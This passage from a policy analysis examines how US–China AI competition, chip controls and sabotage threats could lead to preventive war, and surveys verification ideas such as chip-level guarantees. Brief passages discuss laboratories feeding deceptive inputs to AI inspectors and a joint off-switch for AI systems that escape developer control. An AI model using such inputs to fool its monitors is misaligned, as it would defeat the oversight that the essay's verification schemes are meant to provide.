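Allies lost more from the ban. It covered British, Japanese and Australian users as well as Chinese ones, and the government first relaxed it for organisations in the United States. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built its systems around Claude would have had no warning. The episode gives allied governments a reason to turn to models that Washington cannot switch off, either by developing their own or by using open ones, the best of which were Chinese at the end of 2026.

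### The NSA's cryptography request

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Only a small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found in their research, and said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

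In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The government had reportedly made only a request, so it got an answer within days but could not count on the companies to comply. It might try to apply export controls to the findings, but a general ban on research would be harder to justify under export law.

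The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that researchers should disclose such weaknesses carefully but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A weakness in a widely used method is a mathematical fact, so a Chinese or European team with a good enough model can find it too. Replacing the encryption used by banks, phones and governments usually takes years. If Chinese models are only months behind, an American pause might not delay the discovery long enough to complete that work.

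Keeping a particular attack secret while engineers prepare a replacement makes more sense, because it gives defenders a head start without stopping anyone from looking for other weaknesses. But the engineers need to know about the flaw to fix it, and many of them work in other countries, for example at allied banks. If only the NSA and a small American team knew of the flaw, allies might also suspect the NSA of keeping it for its own use, since the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

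## When threats and restrictions could lead to war

Chip controls, secrecy and threats of sabotage can all convince a government that its rival will soon be much stronger and that it has little time to respond. Governments in this position have sometimes chosen preventive war, attacking while they still had a good chance of winning.

### Why a declining state might attack

War harms both sides, so two rational governments should do better by agreeing on a settlement that reflects who would probably win. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that nobody can force a state to keep its promises. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms for the future, but both sides know it will be able to demand better ones once it is stronger.

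A two-period example shows how this can cause a war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, each side loses 0.1 and the winner keeps both prizes. One state is rising, and its chance of winning a war would grow from 0.3 today to 0.8 tomorrow.

If the declining state fights today, it has a 0.7 chance of winning prizes worth 2, so it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1, today. Tomorrow it could expect only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1, or 0.1, from a war, so the rising state would need to offer it no more than 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, so the declining state fights.

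Both states would be better off if the rising state could bind itself to hand over 0.35 tomorrow. The declining state would get up to 1.35 instead of 1.3, and the rising state would get 0.65 instead of the 0.5 it can expect from a war today. But tomorrow the rising state will have no reason to hand over more than 0.1.

A smaller shift in power does not cause a war. If the rising state's chance of winning grows only to 0.5, the declining state could expect 0.4 from a war tomorrow, so the rising state must offer it at least that much. Peace is then worth up to 1.4 to the declining state, more than the 1.3 it could expect from fighting today. War becomes the better option for the declining state only if the rising state's chance of winning will grow beyond 0.6.

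These results assume that both states know the odds, care only about average outcomes, and value tomorrow as much as today, and that the rising state sets tomorrow's terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) instead has the declining state make the offers. Tomorrow, the declining state then has to give the rising state only what it could get by fighting, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and keeps the remaining 0.3. Peace is then worth up to 1.3 to the declining state, the same as war. In real negotiations, neither side usually dictates terms, so whether a rise to between 0.6 and 0.8 leads to war depends on who bargains better.

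Powell's general rule is that states fight when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In his model with endless periods, a war that destroys 20% of everything at stake is worth fighting only if the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy half, the chance would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible, so the war would not be worth fighting.

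Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia after conquering Kuwait in 1990, it would have gained great influence over the price of oil, though it would not have invaded the United States. Chinese leaders could similarly fear the terms that a much stronger United States might impose on trade or Taiwan, without expecting an invasion of China.

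The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use its new strength in the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear made them willing to take a terrible risk in a crisis about something else. A government that fears losing the AI race might take a similar risk in an unrelated dispute, such as one over a shipping lane.

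Attacks on an AI project would probably be much smaller than the all-out war in the example, which makes them more tempting. If the declining state could stop the shift in power, the rising state's chance of winning would still be 0.3 tomorrow, and the declining state could count on at least 0.6 instead of 0.1. If striking meant losing 0.1, a strike would be worth trying as long as it had more than a 20% chance of working and the victim did not retaliate. As Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, small or secret attacks are also harder to deter than great-power wars, but they can grow into large wars.

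### Whether AI could shift power that fast

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make leaders consider a preventive attack over AGI. Its main finding, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, is that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains for whoever is first. In the example, these beliefs amount to expecting a large shift in power between today and tomorrow that the declining state cannot later reverse.

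Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials who understand how powerful AI may become could be more inclined to attack a rival, but those who do not will be unprepared.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence. It concludes that the risk of war is significant, mostly because states cannot make binding promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think preventive war is especially plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

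There are good reasons to doubt that power will shift so quickly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, with nobody sure how large or lasting any lead is. The estimates that put China only months behind fit this view. In his chapter of the collection, Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs manufacturing, funding and training before it changes a battle. These steps involve thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

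Hacking is an exception, because a country can use a better hacking model without building factories. The progress of OpenAI's recent models suggests that a rival's cyber capabilities could jump within a few months. It is much less clear whether such a jump would change who would win a war.

### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe about them

Fearon's 2025 chapter argues that AGI would not cancel the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that each side can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. He compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons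 make an invasion very unlikely.

A state with AGI could escape this situation only by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack that nobody could rehearse, or by stopping nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks the second is even harder. A state facing a very good missile defence could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the other country. After the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. If AI made the oceans easy to search, submarines could hide in very large lakes instead. Hacking might disable a rival's command system for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their owner restored control.

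Suppose the two-period example also includes a 5% chance that any war goes nuclear, which would do damage of 10 to each side. This raises the expected damage from war by 0.5, to 0.6. Fighting today is then worth only 0.8 to the declining state, so it would do better to accept all of today's prize even if it got nothing tomorrow. It could probably keep something tomorrow too, since the rising state would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

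Mueller replies to this kind of reassurance that leaders act on what they believe, even if they are mistaken. Suppose the declining state's leaders expect to be helpless tomorrow and to suffer foreign domination, which they value at −1. Peace is then worth 0 to them, since they get 1 today and lose 1 tomorrow. War today is worth 0.5, after subtracting 0.3 for the chance that they lose and are dominated anyway.

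| What the declining state believes | Value of war today | Most it can count on from peace |
|---|---|---|
| War carries no nuclear risk | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| War carries a 5% nuclear risk | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| War carries the same risk, but peace means domination tomorrow | 0.5 | 0 |

The weapons are the same in the last two rows. Only the belief about tomorrow differs, and it turns peace back into war.

Fearon and Mueller can both be right, because Fearon mostly describes what AGI could do and Mueller what governments might decide. Fearon argues that nobody can test a disarming strike, which should make an attacker hesitate. But this is less reassuring than it looks, because the defender cannot test whether its weapons would survive one either. The defender may respond by building more weapons, hiding them in riskier places or preparing to launch them sooner, and Fearon accepts that such measures could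 be dangerous.

Mueller does not think war is likely. It would require both a government that wants to attack and a failure of deterrence, and leaders tend to avoid wars they know are very risky. He advises the United States not to exaggerate AGI's military benefits while it is ahead of an insecure rival. The U.S. government has limited control over such claims, since AI companies can attract investment by promising enormous change.

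Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Kreps wants a fast and fairly open race to shorten the uncertain period before AGI, and hopes that governments could then use AGI to simulate crises and predict how a rival would interpret their actions. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous. Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines, doctrines and treaties, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete evidence.

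Kreps's remedy targets another cause of war that Fearon identified in 1995, which is that states hide what they know about their own strength. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side about an even chance. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. More openness about AI would make such misjudgements less likely.

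But openness would not prevent war in the two-period example, where the states fight even though both know the odds. A faster race also makes the shift in power in each period larger, and in an open race the declining state could see how little time it had left. Kreps is probably right that secrecy is dangerous, and Brundage is probably right that speed is too. A slow, open race would be safer than a fast or secret one, though the leading state has the least reason to agree to it.

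### How the tools work against each other

A government that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects needs to be able to see them. Strong security around model weights makes this harder, because the measures that keep spies from copying a model also keep them from learning what it can do. If the government cannot tell whether a rival's secret project will raise the rival's chance of winning a future war to 0.4 or to 0.8, it has to guess. In the example, where the turning point is 0.6, it would attack if it thought 0.8 was more likely, so it might start a war over a project that would have changed very little.

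Good security also makes a lead last longer, so a rival that can no longer steal or copy models has more to fear from waiting.

But weak security also lets terrorists and reckless governments steal dangerous models. Brundage suggests that the United States and China may each prefer the other to have strong security, just as each would rather the other guard its nuclear weapons well. Security conflicts less with openness if a company protects its weights while its government reveals the size and purpose of the project. Rivals would still need some way to check these disclosures.

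Better defences for data centres can change how a rival attacks as well as whether it does. If hackers can no longer disrupt a project, a government that wants to stop it would have to use missiles. Suppose a cyberattack carries a 2% risk of starting a war and a missile strike carries a 30% risk. Blocking cyberattacks then makes war less likely only if fewer than one in fifteen governments that would have hacked the project bomb it instead. Most would probably give up, since even Stuxnet was partly a way to avoid an air strike, but a government that expected a rival to dominate it permanently might still bomb the project.

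Building a fortified data centre also gives a rival a reason to attack early if it could destroy the site during construction but not afterwards. An underground site would take years to build. This is another instance of the preventive war problem.

Spreading a project over many sites, with spare chips and copies of the models, seems safer than making a few sites very hard to hack, because a rival would gain little from hacking or bombing any one of them. The worst combination is excellent cyber defence around a few exposed buildings, since a rival that couldn't hack them could still bomb them, which is more dangerous. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller favour would still worry a rival that relied on sabotage to keep up.

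Preparing for sabotage can create an advantage for whoever strikes first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but know that the other could shoot them in the back. Suppose two equal states are dividing a prize worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and whoever attacks first has a 0.6 chance of winning. Each can expect 0.5 from a surprise attack, so an equal split is just enough to satisfy both. If the chance rises to 0.7, each needs at least 0.6, which no split can provide because the two shares would add up to 1.2.

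Secret access to a rival's command systems or data centres could have this effect, especially if the rival's AI might find and remove it at any moment. In 1995 Fearon doubted that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, but he thought they leave less room for a settlement when states are already in dispute. His 2025 chapter mentions that hacking can also mildly discourage an attack, because if both sides suspect their systems have been hacked, neither can be sure that a complicated military operation will work.

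### Chip controls and fear of falling behind

Chip controls make a Chinese preventive attack more likely if they turn a modest American lead into a large one. In the two-period example, America's chance of winning would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 without the controls, and there would be no war. If the controls hold China back and raise that chance to 0.7 instead, China may prefer to fight.

The controls also make an American preventive attack less likely, because the United States has less to fear from a slower rival. CNAS advised Washington to consider extreme measures, including strikes on data centres, if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents and hazards monitor, records wide criticism of the idea as reckless. If controls make such a breakthrough less likely, a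 president is less likely to have to consider these measures.

The first effect matters more at present because the United States leads. But export controls explain only part of the gap. Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power because of limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese leaders would therefore have reason to fear falling behind even without the controls.

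So far, fear seems to have made some Chinese officials more interested in talks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the power of new AI systems had unnerved China and that some of its officials were privately discussing forms of arms control. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who used to work at the National Security Council, said that China "appear[s] more interested" in talks about AI than in talks about nuclear weapons or missile defence. This evidence is thin because private discussions are not binding, but it suggests that a rival can respond to a growing gap by bargaining, particularly if it thinks the other side will bargain too.

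### Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy these chips freely, a war that stopped the factories would have hurt the AI industries of both China and the United States. People often call this dependence Taiwan's "silicon shield". If the United States cuts China off from the chips, China has less to lose from a war, while the United States still has a great deal to lose. A Chinese government desperate to slow American AI might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to do it without attacking American territory.

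This argument is weaker than it appears. China still depends on Taiwanese factories for the Nvidia chips that it smuggles in or rents abroad. Stopping production would leave existing chips running, and the United States has several times as many of them as China. Factories in South Korea and the United States could replace some of the lost output, while China's chipmakers are far behind. China probably could not keep captured factories working, because they need a constant supply of foreign parts, materials and maintenance. A blockade would therefore freeze the American lead for a while instead of removing it.

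Better enforcement weakens the shield. If the November 2026 rule ends most rentals and the United States also stops smuggling, China will lose the benefits it now gets from Taiwan's most advanced factories, though it will still need the island's ordinary chips.

Supporters can reply that the controls protect Taiwan by slowing China's military use of AI, which makes an invasion less likely to succeed. Beijing also claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, so whether it attacks would depend mostly on politics and the military odds. On balance, the controls probably make Taiwan slightly less safe by removing one reason for restraint. But a Chinese government would be likely to go to war over them only if it expected AGI soon and thought it would be decisive.

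The chips do make a Taiwan crisis more dangerous if one begins for some other reason. In Fearon's auction, the risk each side will accept depends on how much it cares about the outcome. American leaders who thought the island's factories would decide the AI race would accept more risk to defend it. That should help deter an invasion, but it also means that two nuclear powers would both be willing to accept a high risk of war.

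Sabotage would also be especially dangerous during a Taiwan crisis. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to pressure its government. If Chinese hackers disabled the power supply of an American data centre during a blockade, Washington could not easily tell whether they wanted to slow an AI project or were starting a wider attack. Intrusions like Volt Typhoon's could serve both purposes.

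### Russia and other third parties

Most of this reasoning covers only the United States and China. Russia is too far behind in AI to have much hope of winning a race, but it has a very large nuclear arsenal. An American system that could find Chinese submarines could find Russian ones too. Russia would then be a declining state with no AI project of its own to bargain with, and slowing one of the leaders would not help it much if the other continued. It would probably rely on more nuclear weapons and new ways to deliver them, as it did with Poseidon.

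Russia could also benefit from a conflict between the United States and China. Its hackers might attack an American laboratory with tools that Chinese groups use, so that the United States would blame China. This would be risky, because American intelligence might discover the truth, but the United States would have to decide quickly if it thought superintelligence was close.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a sabotage standoff is stronger with more countries involved, but each additional country also adds chances for a mistake. If each of four countries had a 5% chance per year of attacking a harmless project because of a false alarm, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 19%. Countries also judge their rivals by different evidence and have different ideas of what is intolerable.

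Allies can be drawn into a conflict if they host data centres. The United States could make its AI industry more resilient by placing some computing power in friendly countries, but an attack on those sites would also be an attack on the host countries, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres were. An ally might also push for action that its larger partner would rather avoid, as Israel did before Stuxnet.

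### Accidents and misreading

Brundage warns of a "flash war", which he compares to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made prices collapse within minutes. Two countries' automated systems might respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before any leader understands what is happening. Hotlines would be too slow unless governments had prepared for this.

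Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Crises have produced many false alarms and collisions, but leaders still had to decide to fight before a war began. Brundage replies that leaders always had at least a little time to decide, and that automated systems could take that time away. The historical record is therefore reassuring only as long as people keep control of decisions to use force, and even then they may act on bad information.

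An incident from the spring of 2026 shows how this could happen. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. This account comes from a CNN report of 18 September based on four anonymous sources (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

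Who made the mistake is less clear. The Straits Times attributes the false identification of the cargo to the analyst, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes the report as AI-generated. Either way, a single bad report brought the US close to a military operation against a ship from another nuclear power.

The claim that this almost started a war is exaggerated. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody fought, and no AI was involved in the original mistake. A boarding at sea could have gone worse, particularly if someone had been killed, but a war would still have required China to choose a military response and the United States to escalate in turn.

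The incident is more useful as a warning about threats to sabotage AI projects. An analyst trying to detect fully automated research would have to interpret chip purchases, electricity use and intercepted messages, which are more ambiguous than a ship's cargo. Searching a ship can settle what it was carrying, but after an attack on a data centre it may be impossible to prove that the project was harmless. A government that already thought it was running out of time would also be more likely to act before checking.

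AI can make leaders trust information too much or too little. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that it may give them false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, says that cheap AI fakes are making military and civilian leaders doubt digital information in general. Leaders may therefore attack because of a false report, or dismiss a true message that the other side sent to calm things down.

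In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a sensible rule against a flash war, but it would still allow a president to order an attack based on a false AI-written report. The Arms Control Association therefore wants governments to examine the sensors, intelligence and conventional weapons systems that influence nuclear decisions, as well as nuclear command systems.

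## Reassurance and verification between rivals

A threat deters a state only if the state expects to be left alone when it complies. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

Suppose that sabotage would do a state 100 units of harm, and that the state sees an 80% chance of being sabotaged if it races and a 60% chance if it holds back. Holding back then reduces its expected harm by only 20 units. If its opponent were certain to sabotage it for racing, the reduction would rise to 40 units. If the opponent instead lowered the chance of sabotage when the state holds back to 20%, the reduction would rise to 60 units.

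Washington would have to promise more than an end to sabotage, because American companies are ahead. China could hold back, suffer no attack and still face an American superintelligence. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe a government's actions over its words when the two conflict. A promise not to dominate China will be unconvincing while American officials talk about winning the race.

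### What the United States would promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to use AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". Under this promise, the United States would continue developing AI and might become able to overpower every rival. It could still outgrow China and keep its alliances. Patell and Guest justify the promise by American interests alone, because a preventive war with a major power would do the United States enormous harm even if it won.

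In one model, a rival that attacks early loses *c* from the war. A rival that waits loses a larger amount, *V*, if the United States tramples it. The rival therefore attacks if it thinks its chance of being trampled is above *c*/*V*. If *c* is 30 and *V* is 100, that threshold is 30%.

The promise does not have to be perfect if the rival has other doubts. Suppose China would attack if it saw a 30% or greater chance that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to trample China. China sees a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it in that case, and an 80% chance that Washington would then use it this way. The overall chance is 39%, so China attacks. Measures that cut the last figure to 60% would lower the overall chance to 29% and prevent the war. If China were certain that the United States was about to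 gain a decisive advantage, Washington would have to bring the last figure below 30%.

Verbal assurances alone do little to reassure China, because a government that secretly planned to dominate it would say the same things. Patell and Guest therefore ask what a lying government would lose by taking each kind of measure.

| Kind of measure | Possible example | Effect on a government that plans to break its promise |
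|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow, so that breaking it damages the country's reputation | Works only if the damage exceeds the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now on making AI refuse to help with trampling | None, because the money is gone either way |
| Instalment cost | A commitment to keep paying for that work every year | None, because it pays whatever it does later |
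| Reducible cost | Assets that the country loses only if it breaks its promise | Works if the assets are valuable enough |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Weapons that cannot strike first | Removes the option, if the guarantee really works |

Suppose domination is worth 1,000 to a dishonest government. If the penalty for breaking its promise is 100, it still gains 900 by breaking it. If it instead spends 100 in advance, with no penalty, it ends up with 900 if it breaks the promise and −100 if it keeps it. The difference is still 1,000, so spending in advance doesn't reduce its incentive to break the promise.

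Patell and Guest suggest several steps that the United States could take soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike and on being told about covert action sooner. These requirements would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by leading China to think such weapons were coming.

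None of these steps would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest hope that several together might be. They consider reducible costs some of the most promising measures that work by imposing costs. For instance, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

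A foreclosure guarantee would be even stronger, and would completely reassure a rival that was confident in it. One version is a weapon that fires only in response to aggression. But such a weapon has to determine who attacked whom, and both sides would have reasons to mislead it. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace only has to determine its location, which is easier.

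### Whether anything can bind the winner

One objection is that a state with a decisive advantage no longer has to keep its promises, and Patell and Guest accept much of it. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it, and foreign governments may no longer be able to. A sum of money that is large today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. The United States might take its chips back by force. Its leaders could also change their minds, or lose an election to people who never supported the promise.

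Patell and Guest offer two partial answers. If the country holding the chips could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the United States would have to strike both that country and the rival at the same time. The promise also may not have to last forever, because the rival might catch up.

They also discuss automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike. They cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that automatic penalties can still depend on governments to enforce them.

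The objection defeats any promise that relies on punishing the United States after it has won. It is weaker against physical limits that the United States accepts beforehand, but those limits have gaps. An AI system that refuses to help with an attack could still help design a successor that does not refuse, or a civilian technology that soldiers can adapt. Locking the limits into every later generation of AI would make it harder to correct an AI system's mistakes.

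However, if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, rivals will always be able to punish the United States, so ordinary promises will remain somewhat credible. Restraint is therefore most useful in the uncertain situation that Patell and Guest consider realistic, and least useful if China becomes sure it is about to lose everything.

### What a rival would have to check

The United States and China would each want to verify the other's limits. If they agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without telling the other, each would begin by declaring its chip factories, stocks of AI chips, data centres and large training runs.

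The other side would then compare the declaration with what it could see from outside. Satellites can show large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. If a country had made or imported a million chips but its declared data centres held 900,000, it would have to explain the other 100,000. After that, inspectors or devices on the chips would have to confirm what outsiders cannot see.

| Question | What the country declares | What rivals can see from outside | What inspectors or hardware must confirm | What can stay secret |
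|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips are there? | Production, imports and stocks | Factories and trade records | Serial numbers and samples | Prices and customers |
| Where are they? | A list of data centres | Buildings, cooling and power supply | That the chips match the list | Most other equipment |
| What are they doing? | Large training runs | Very little | The size and length of each run | Weights, data and methods |
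| What can a model do? | Results of agreed tests | Little before release | That the tested model is the one in use | Weights, and possibly the detailed results |
| Are there hidden projects? | Nothing that proves there are none | Construction, power use and missing chips | Visits to suspicious sites | Unrelated work, if the visits are narrow enough |

The last row is the hardest. Patell and Guest point out that a rival must believe both that the known systems comply with the rules and that no secret ones exist, and opening a declared data centre does nothing to prove the second.

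American chip controls would complicate the first declaration. China may have hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and declaring them honestly would give American prosecutors a list. Washington would probably have to promise not to use the declaration against the chips' owners, which would reward years of smuggling.

### Guarantees built into chips

Inspectors cannot watch every chip, so some researchers want to build verification into the hardware. In *Part III* of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. An extra processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure. Unlike a location check, which shows only where a chip is, the processor could give other countries trustworthy statements about what the chip had done, or prevent the chip from breaking agreed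 rules.

Rival governments would have to trust the design. A weakness planted by one side's engineers could be very hard to find, and people have long suspected the NSA of planting one in an encryption standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest three approaches: experts from many countries could review an existing design, the rivals could develop a new one together, or each bloc could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the two disagreed. In their illustration, duplicating the processor raises security costs from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

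The factories would also need to be monitored. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives from each bloc on site, randomly assigning finished devices to customers, and testing perhaps one device in every 1,000 in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63% chance of testing at least one. With 10,000, detection would be almost certain, provided the tests could recognise the tampering.

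Sampling that gives each device a 0.1% chance of being tested suits a rule against secretly training huge models, because breaking that rule would take many compromised chips. It would do little to stop someone from taking a model out of the system, which Aarne and Petrie think may require compromising only one device.

Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version of this system could grow fairly quickly, but that reaching very high confidence would take longer. A related 2025 study cited by Patell and Guest estimated that the technology could take "several years" to develop. Meanwhile, chips without the extra processor would remain in use, so countries would have to register them or wait for them to go out of date.

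### AI inspectors and joint off-switches

Two governments could use an AI system to inspect laboratories without either having to show its weights or methods to the other's officials. They would agree on the system's questions, let it examine a laboratory's code and records, and allow it to report only whether the laboratory had followed the rules.

The approach would require both sides to trust the same AI inspector. A laboratory would have a strong incentive to look for inputs that deceive the inspector, and Patell and Guest note that current AI systems are vulnerable to such inputs. The inspector would also receive only the records its host provides, so trustworthy hardware would still be needed to confirm that they were complete. Better models should make reading and checking the records much easier, but they won't solve either problem.

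A joint off-switch would let two rival governments stop dangerous AI systems, for example if one escaped its developers' control. The governments could build one using operating licences for chips, which Aarne and Petrie mention. Each chip would run only while it had a current licence signed by both governments, so either could stop it by refusing to renew the licence.

A government that refused to renew a rival's 30-day chip licence might have to wait a month for the chips to stop, which could be too long in an emergency. A one-hour licence would stop them quickly, but a broken connection or an angry official could then also shut down the rival's hospitals and banks. Requiring both governments to agree before a shutdown would prevent such abuse, but a government that wanted to keep racing could then block the shutdown.

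Such a switch would need the same tamper-resistant hardware as flexHEGs, so it is unlikely to be ready sooner. Patell and Guest describe their automatic version as speculative and say it needs significant technical work. They add that a crude manual version may already exist, because hacking groups like Volt Typhoon have had access to American infrastructure.

### Whether threats or inspections come first

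Supporters of sabotage threats want to use them to get rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would already need inspections to enforce a finely drawn red line. A limited reply is that states could start with a red line against something spies can already detect, such as the construction of an underground data centre.

The history of nuclear arms control supports a broader version of this reply. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, partly because satellites could count them, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They did not agree to extensive inspections on each other's territory until 1987. The AI equivalent of the 1972 agreement would be a limit on the largest data centres. But the two countries took 15 years to get from that agreement to extensive inspections, and rivals in AI may have much less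 time.

A state may also want to admit inspectors for its own protection. In the earlier example of intelligence agencies watching for a bid for dominance, only about 32% of alarms were real. If inspections cleared up three quarters of the false alarms, about 65% of the remaining alarms would be real. An innocent government would then be less likely to be attacked by mistake. It might still refuse inspections if the inspectors could learn too much.

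The United States could also reward China for accepting verification by selling it better chips on condition that they carry verification hardware. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Chips suit this approach because buyers need new ones every few years. The current H200 policy brings Washington revenue but very little information about how China uses the chips.

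These replies show that the circle can be broken in principle. But they rely more on visible limits, self-protection and trade than on sabotage, so they do not support the claim that threats are the main route to inspections.

### Separating military from civilian AI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about inspecting AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and are so widespread that inspections expose too many other secrets.

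Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it is used in only a small part of the economy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry. Vaynman and Volpe think an inspector examining a leading AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government planned to use it. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

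They expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise too. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it could look like an automated cargo ship until it launched a missile. But governments' choices can also make weapons easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Governments made these choices to protect the missiles and lift heavier cargo, but the choices also made the two easy to tell apart.

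Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would create such differences deliberately. Members would add digital watermarks or special hardware to military AI, run it on separate networks, and require its decisions to be explainable to auditors. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and kept India out of the trade until 2008.

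Companies might join for commercial reasons. Buyers pay more for certified wood, for instance. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are large customers for AI and could offer similar incentives.

The cartel's weak point is cheating, because a watermark identifies only the systems that a state chooses to mark, and a state with a secret weapon would leave it unmarked. Catching the cheat would require the intrusive inspections that Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse. They accept that the cartel works only if cheating brings a small, brief advantage and if reaching AGI first does not let a country eliminate its rivals. The cartel could therefore make ordinary military competition safer, but it would probably collapse once governments believed that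 a decisive advantage was within reach.

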